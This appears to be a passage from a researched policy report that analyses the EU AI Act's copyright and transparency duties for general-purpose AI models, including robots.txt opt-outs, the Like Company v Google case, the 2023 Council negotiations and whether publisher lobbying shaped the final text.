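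If the developer instead makes its copies on servers in Frankfurt, EU copyright law applies directly and the newspaper doesn't need the recital. The recital doesn't help the newspaper if it never opted out, wherever the servers are, because the developer then has no reservation to honour.

### Robots.txt and the Code of Practice

Article 53(1)(c) doesn't specify which opt-outs a developer has to recognise. The Code of Practice of July 2025 adds some detail for companies that sign it. Its copyright chapter commits them to drawing up and implementing a copyright policy. When crawling the web, they may not circumvent paywalls, and they must exclude sites that courts or public authorities have recognised as persistent large-scale infringers. They also agree to follow robots.txt and other suitable machine-readable protocols, to reduce the risk of infringing output, and to give rightsholders a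 contact point for complaints.

The EPC had rejected the third draft four months earlier in *EPC submits its response to the Third Draft of the AI Code* (2025). It objected that the draft reduced copyright compliance to "reasonable efforts" and dealt only with web crawling, ignoring the other ways developers collect data. The second objection is still a fair criticism of the final chapter, whose commitments on lawful access and opt-outs cover crawling but not ready-made datasets.

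The EPC called robots.txt an "unfit for purpose voluntary protocol". The file is only a request, which a crawler can ignore. Citing the analytics company TollBit, the EPC said that bots bypassing robots.txt increased by more than 40% between the third and fourth quarters of 2024. Scraping by unidentified bots was about as common as scraping by identified AI bots. These figures are a good reason not to rely on robots.txt alone, but they are weaker evidence against the Code, since its signatories promise to obey the file. However, it would be hard to catch a signatory that broke this promise with an unidentified bot.

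The EPC also wanted developers to recognise opt-outs in ordinary language, such as a sentence in a website's terms and conditions. In a speech the EPC published, its chairman, Christian Van Thillo, called for a move "away from robots.txt" and for AI companies to respect those terms. A sentence can express conditions that a simple block can't, for instance that researchers may mine the site but commercial developers may not. However, a crawler visiting millions of sites may misread it.

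The EPC complained that the draft Code contained no meaningful obligation to obtain permission from rightsholders. The Act itself contains no such obligation. It requires companies to honour opt-outs, and a code that helps them show compliance with that duty can't easily replace it with a duty to get permission first. The EPC concluded that "No Code would be better than one that legitimises non-compliance".

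AI companies have since tried to improve robots.txt. According to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect a common robots.txt signal for opting out of AI training. The signal does not cover articles that a chatbot fetches while answering a question.

### *Like Company v Google Ireland*

In case C-250/25 before the Court of Justice, Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, accuses Google of using their articles to train the models behind its Gemini chatbot and of reproducing them in answers. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that the company relies on the press publishers' right, a separate right over the online use of press publications by internet services, rather than on copyright in the articles.

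On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the Court of Justice of the European Union to reject the two questions about training as inadmissible. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he found no evidence that Google had trained on the company's articles. He also concluded that training is not an "online use" of a press publication. If the Court agreed, publishers would have to rely on copyright to challenge training, because their special right would not cover it.

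Szpunar nonetheless answered that the mining exception generally permits training. He also considered the three-step test, under which copyright exceptions must be limited to special cases, not conflict with normal exploitation of a work and not unreasonably harm the rightsholder. He thought the test did not require a narrower reading of the exception.

Under the exception, developers still may not take works from obvious piracy sites or circumvent technical protection, Cornelißen reports, and they must respect opt-outs. Szpunar accepted robots.txt and Google's own control, Google-Extended, as ways of opting out. He thought website terms might also be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret them, which partly supports the EPC's position. He pointed to the training-content summary as a way to check whether developers respect opt-outs. The summary gives publishers little help with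 this, because no provider assessed in August 2026 had named the websites it crawled.

Google argued at the hearing that Hungarian law could not apply where the training happened, according to TechnoLlama's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright*. Szpunar included training outside the EU among the questions he considered hypothetical. If the Court follows him in declaring those questions inadmissible, its judgment may not resolve the dispute over recital 106.

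Szpunar's view of the chatbot's answers was more favourable to publishers. He considered that an answer based on a retrieved article can infringe the press publishers' right if the chatbot got around a paywall or similar barrier, or if the answer copies the article's expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. Anyone may still repeat the facts. He held the provider responsible if such use is inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against it. Rijo reported that Szpunar also rejected Google's argument that publishers implicitly license freely accessible articles for reuse by chatbots.

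Like Company may not benefit much. Its only example was a Gemini summary of an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. The summary included the dimensions of a pool that the article never mentioned, and Szpunar thought the example did not appear to meet his test.

The same day, the European Publishers Council welcomed "important elements" of the opinion but questioned whether part of it would affect publishers' ability to control and license AI services' use of their journalism. The opinion does limit that ability. Publishers can't charge when a chatbot retells facts from a lawfully accessed article in different words, and they can't charge for training on open web pages unless they have opted out.

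The judges have begun their deliberations. They had set no date for a judgment by 4 November, and they had still not ruled when *Beyond AI News Summaries* (Fernández Carballo, 2026) discussed the opinion on 23 November.

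## Binding duties or self-regulation: the Council, the December deal and the question of influence

The duties that publishers now find too weak nearly didn't become law. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy wanted developers of foundation models to regulate themselves, which could have removed the copyright clause and the other duties in that part of the text.

A law can impose a duty on developers and let a regulator fine those that ignore it. Under a code of conduct, developers promise to follow rules they have often helped to write, and those that break their promise mostly risk bad publicity. Publishers worried about developers that kept their training data secret, and those developers had little reason to sign a strict code.

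### The case against new copyright duties

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology lobby, opposed copyright rules in the Act while Parliament was still drafting them. In *Europe's AI Act Risks Being Derailed by Last-minute Copyright Debate*, a spring 2023 post on its policy blog, the Disruptive Competition Project, CCIA argued that publishers could already forbid training or charge for it by opting out or using a paywall. It quoted Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner for the internal market, as saying that AI-made art "does not deserve specific legislative intervention". It also warned that late additions could prevent a deal before the end of the year.

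CCIA acknowledged concerns that existing copyright rules were underenforced. It replied that European regulators could cope with AI, and cited the task force that data protection authorities had just set up after Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT. The comparison is weak because a data protection authority can open an investigation and demand documents, while a newspaper that suspects a developer of copying its articles generally has to bring its own case with whatever evidence it can find.

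Some publishers also opposed the new duties. European Independent Media Publishers (EIMP) represents more than 1,000 outlets, including small, local and digital-only ones. In *AI and copyright* (September 2023), EIMP asked lawmakers not to rush into regulating the subject. It considered the AI Act a product safety law and therefore the wrong place for copyright rules. It was open to updating those rules, but only after an impact assessment and a public consultation.

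EIMP wrongly claimed that Parliament's negotiating position contained no copyright provision, since Parliament had adopted one in June. But its complaint that the provision had no impact assessment was fair, because the provision had not been in the Commission's proposal.

Publishers may have disagreed partly because they differ in size. A large media group can hope to license its archive to an AI developer. A local news site has less to license, and if it depends on online platforms for its readers, it may worry more about side effects. However, EIMP didn't give this as its reason.

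### The rightsholders' reply

The rightsholders agreed with CCIA that copyright law already applied to AI. In the July 2023 statement, the EPC and its allies argued that they needed records to enforce that law. GESAC, the umbrella group for authors' royalty societies, also published the statement as *AI Act and use of copyright-protected content in AI systems*. Thirteen creators' organisations were blunter in a November 2023 letter, the European Writers' Council's *For an innovation and creator friendly AI Act* (2023). They wrote that without strong record-keeping and transparency duties, none of the protections in EU data protection and copyright law had "the slightest chance to work".

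This is a good answer to the claim that existing law was enough, but it doesn't deal with the cost to developers. The Center for Research on Foundation Models at Stanford University roughly estimated that describing data sources and summarising the data would involve "some cost", compared with "minimal cost" for most other disclosures (Stanford CRFM, 2023). It reasoned that developers should already be recording their sources, but might need lawyers to review what they published because it could expose them to liability. That exposure was much of the reason publishers wanted the disclosures.

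### From the Council's 2022 position to the Spanish proposals

The Council's 2022 position contained no copyright duty. An undated MLex summary on LexisNexis describes Spain, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2023, as sceptical of Parliament's clause requiring developers to disclose their use of copyrighted data. By the autumn, however, the Spanish presidency was proposing more on copyright than Parliament had.

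Wolters Kluwer quoted the presidency's text as it stood before the talks broke down. That text would have required providers to publish a summary of all the content used for training and information on their internal copyright policy. It also added a new duty to demonstrate "adequate measures" to ensure that training complied with EU copyright law, and with opt-outs in particular.

On 7 November, the presidency added an enforcement plan, which the law firm Akin Gump summarised in *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). The Commission alone would investigate breaches of certain duties on foundation models, on its own initiative or after a complaint, and could demand access to a model.

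### The breakdown of November 2023

Three days later, at a technical meeting on 10 November, France and Germany asked the presidency to withdraw its approach to foundation models. They argued that the rules would hurt European companies such as the French start-up Mistral. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, said in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that that day he would have put the Act's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%".

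On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper. Its central proposal was "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", as quoted in Table.Media's *Berlin, Paris and Rome only want self-commitment for foundation models* (2023). Developers would publish technical data sheets with information on their models, the results of bias studies and the intended uses, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. Regulators could impose sanctions only after repeated breaches of the code.

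The three governments reasoned that the risks lie in how people apply AI rather than in the technology itself. That may be true of a system that screens job applicants, but the reasoning applies poorly to copyright, because the copying that publishers objected to happens when a developer collects training data, before anyone has applied the model.

In DIGITALEUROPE's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), 33 digital industry associations supported the governments and backed limiting the rules on foundation models to transparency standards. They also repeated CCIA's argument that the mining exception and the opt-out could help with copyright problems. Stanford CRFM saw transparency as common ground between Parliament, Spain and the three governments. But the negotiators could have agreed on transparency about bias and intended uses without requiring anything useful to newspapers.

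The EPC signed neither of the two main protest letters from the creative sector. *Letter of concern on the stopped negotiations* (2023), which the European Writers' Council sent alone on 14 November, accused the objecting governments of breaking a consensus that negotiators had reached on 24 October. The second letter, dated 23 November, came from 13 organisations representing writers, translators, journalists, musicians, actors and other creative workers, but no publishers. They supported Parliament and the Spanish presidency, and rejected "light touch self-regulation". They also asked lawmakers not to name the opt-out in the Act because it had not yet been shown to work, but the final text refers to it.

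In CMU's *Creator groups call for EU AI Act to retain strong transparency obligations* (2023), Helen Smith of IMPALA, the association of independent music companies and one of the EPC's allies from July, called for record-keeping duties.

### The compromise

On 28 November, the presidency sent the member states' ambassadors a note setting out a compromise (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023). It contains almost the final wording of both copyright duties, including the template for the summary. The duty to demonstrate "adequate measures" had become a duty to have a policy, and the article no longer required providers to publish information about that policy. Perhaps this was one of the concessions made to win back the reluctant governments, although the note doesn't explain the change.

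The presidency kept the duties in law and offered codes of practice as one way to comply. A provider could follow a code approved by the Commission, or show that it met its duties by other adequate means. The Commission could invite providers to help write the code, while "other relevant stakeholders", which would include publishers, could "support the process".

The last trilogue began on 6 December. By early the next morning, the negotiators had provisional terms for general-purpose models, including detailed summaries of training content, according to a Reuters report cited in IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*. The rules on law enforcement took longer. CCIA had been right that the talks were fragile, but the dispute that nearly ended them was over whether to regulate foundation models at all.

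### Reactions to the deal

The organisations that had signed the July statement with the EPC disagreed about the result. On 11 December, the magazine and newspaper publishers' associations EMMA and ENPA called it disappointing in *Agreement on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). They still wanted "a general and comprehensive documentation requirement" covering every source, and argued that good technical solutions for this already existed.

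The authors' societies were more positive. GESAC's *EU policymakers reach agreement on the AI Act* (2023), published the same day, welcomed "minimum transparency obligations" but called for them to become an "obligation of result", a duty to achieve an outcome rather than merely to try. Negotiators still had to finish the wording. STM, the academic publishers' association, welcomed the deal without such reservations.

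EMMA and ENPA were comparing the December deal with the full records they had asked for. The deal looked much better compared with the November proposal for self-regulation. The EPC's incomplete archive contains no reaction to the deal, so it isn't clear which view the EPC took at the time.

### Defending a "light-touch" text

On 1 February 2024, the EPC joined the coalition of more than 200 organisations that urged the member states to approve the Act the next day. In its full statement, republished by the European Alliance of News Agencies in EANA (2024), the coalition called the duties on general-purpose models "light-touch obligations" and "a minimum basis to build on". EMMA and ENPA also signed it, less than eight weeks after they expressed regret over the deal. None of the 13 creators' organisations from November appears on CEPIC's list of signatories.

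The coalition was addressing governments that worried about burdening AI companies, so it probably meant "light-touch" as reassurance rather than complaint. It went on to argue that the duties would encourage licensing and innovation. The phrase "minimum basis" left room to ask for more later.

The coalition had reason to be nervous, because some governments were still resisting the text in January and had a realistic chance of blocking it in the Council. A law of this kind needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Four governments can block it if they represent more than 35%. France, Germany and Italy together have nearly half the population, so they needed only one more government to block it.

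The ambassadors could only approve or reject the agreed text that day, so stronger copyright duties were not an option. A rejection might have left publishers with no disclosure duty and a new Parliament to persuade after the June elections. If the text passed, publishers could still try to influence the template. Supporting the text therefore made sense even for a publisher who thought its duties too weak. Book publishers took a similar position after the vote, when the Federation of European Publishers' *FEP Statement on the COREPER adoption of the AI Act* welcomed the Act's "basic obligations" on copyright.

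Parliament had approved the Act by 13 March, and the coalition could be more demanding. In SAA's *Joint statement from European creators and rightsholders* (2024), the EPC and its allies called the duties "first tools" and "a first step". They wanted a template that would let them enforce their rights effectively, and a formal, direct role in drafting it. They also counted the technical documentation among their new tools, although only regulators can request it.

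Supporting the Act also helped the coalition's later argument. When the European Publishers Council and its allies rejected the template and the Code of Practice in 2025, they called the outcome "a betrayal of the EU AI Act's objectives", a charge they could hardly have made if they had opposed the Act.

### Fines and enforcement

The Act gives the Commission stronger powers than the three governments had wanted. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider of a general-purpose model for a single intentional or negligent breach, for supplying misleading information, for refusing access to a model or for ignoring an order to correct a problem. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, which is €300 million for a company that turns over €10 billion a year. Article 93 also allows the Commission to require a provider to withdraw a model from the market.

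The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply to new models. A 2026 amendment delayed the rules for high-risk systems but left the duties on general-purpose models unchanged, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU legislators agree to delay for high-risk AI rules*.

The Commission has used only its mildest power, when it requested information from developers that August. There was no sign of a fine by early December.

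A publisher can't start this process itself. Article 89 gives companies that build products on someone else's model a right to complain, but it doesn't mention rightsholders. A publisher can still write to the AI Office, which can decide whether to act.

### Did the EPC shape the result?

Parliament's lead committees adopted a position that included transparency on training data on 11 May 2023. The authors' societies welcomed the vote that day in GESAC's *AI Act* (2023). The EPC and its allies demanded transparency ten weeks later, in July, so their statement can't have caused the committees to include it. It could still look like successful lobbying because the negotiators agreed on a transparency duty in December.

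But publishers had been lobbying before then. CCIA complained in the spring that "some publishers" were calling for new copyright requirements. It didn't name them, and the EPC may have been among them.

The table compares four elements of the final Act with what the EPC's coalition requested in July.

| In the Act | Where it appeared earlier | The coalition's request |
|---|---|---|
| A public summary | Parliament's text, May and June 2023 | Detailed records, available to rightsholders |
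| Coverage of all training content | Spanish proposal, autumn 2023 | Records of protected works |
| A copyright policy that covers opt-outs | Spanish proposal, autumn 2023 | Lawful access, "including by appropriate prior authorisations" |
| Application to models trained abroad (in a recital) | The coalition's own statement, July 2023 | The same principle, for records |

Much of what the coalition got also had other supporters. Creative Commons and COMMUNIA wanted transparency beyond copyrighted data and welcomed the disclosure of copyright policies, though partly to protect the mining exception. If the Spanish presidency was listening to lobbyists on these points, it could as easily have been listening to these two organisations. Their influence is no easier to prove, because they published their statement in October, after the policy duty had been proposed.

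The best evidence for the coalition's influence is the rule on models trained abroad. In July the coalition wanted its rules to apply "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the training or testing may have taken place". Recital 106 applies the rule "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copyright-relevant acts" take place. The presidency's compromise text on general-purpose models of 28 November had no such passage, so someone probably added it late. But lawyers often use this kind of phrase, and similar wording doesn't prove copying. STM also said that the Act broadly reflected principles it had published in 2021, long before anyone drafted the copyright clause.

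Even if the coalition was responsible for the recital, the EPC was only one of 12 signatories, and its own contribution may have been private. An organisation of chairmen and chief executives can probably meet a minister more easily than most lobbies can, and it need not make a public statement about the meeting. The EPC could plausibly have helped to prevent the copyright clause from being dropped this way in November or January, but the public texts don't show it.

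Meeting records and dated drafts could settle more of this. It would be strong evidence of influence if records showed that the EPC sent Parliament's negotiators a paper proposing a "sufficiently detailed summary" in March 2023, and met them before the phrase appeared in a draft. A meeting in June would not be evidence of where the clause came from, though it might help to explain why Parliament defended it. For the recital, the useful documents would be the drafts from December 2023 and any wording that lobbyists sent to the drafters.

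Records from the Spanish presidency would be especially useful, because Spain apparently moved from doubting Parliament's disclosure rule to proposing a broader one within a few months. If Spanish officials met the EPC shortly before that change, and the new draft took up points that only the EPC had raised, the case that the EPC influenced it would be much stronger. If they had already drafted the change after talking to Parliament or COMMUNIA, the EPC would have been asking for something Spain already planned to propose.
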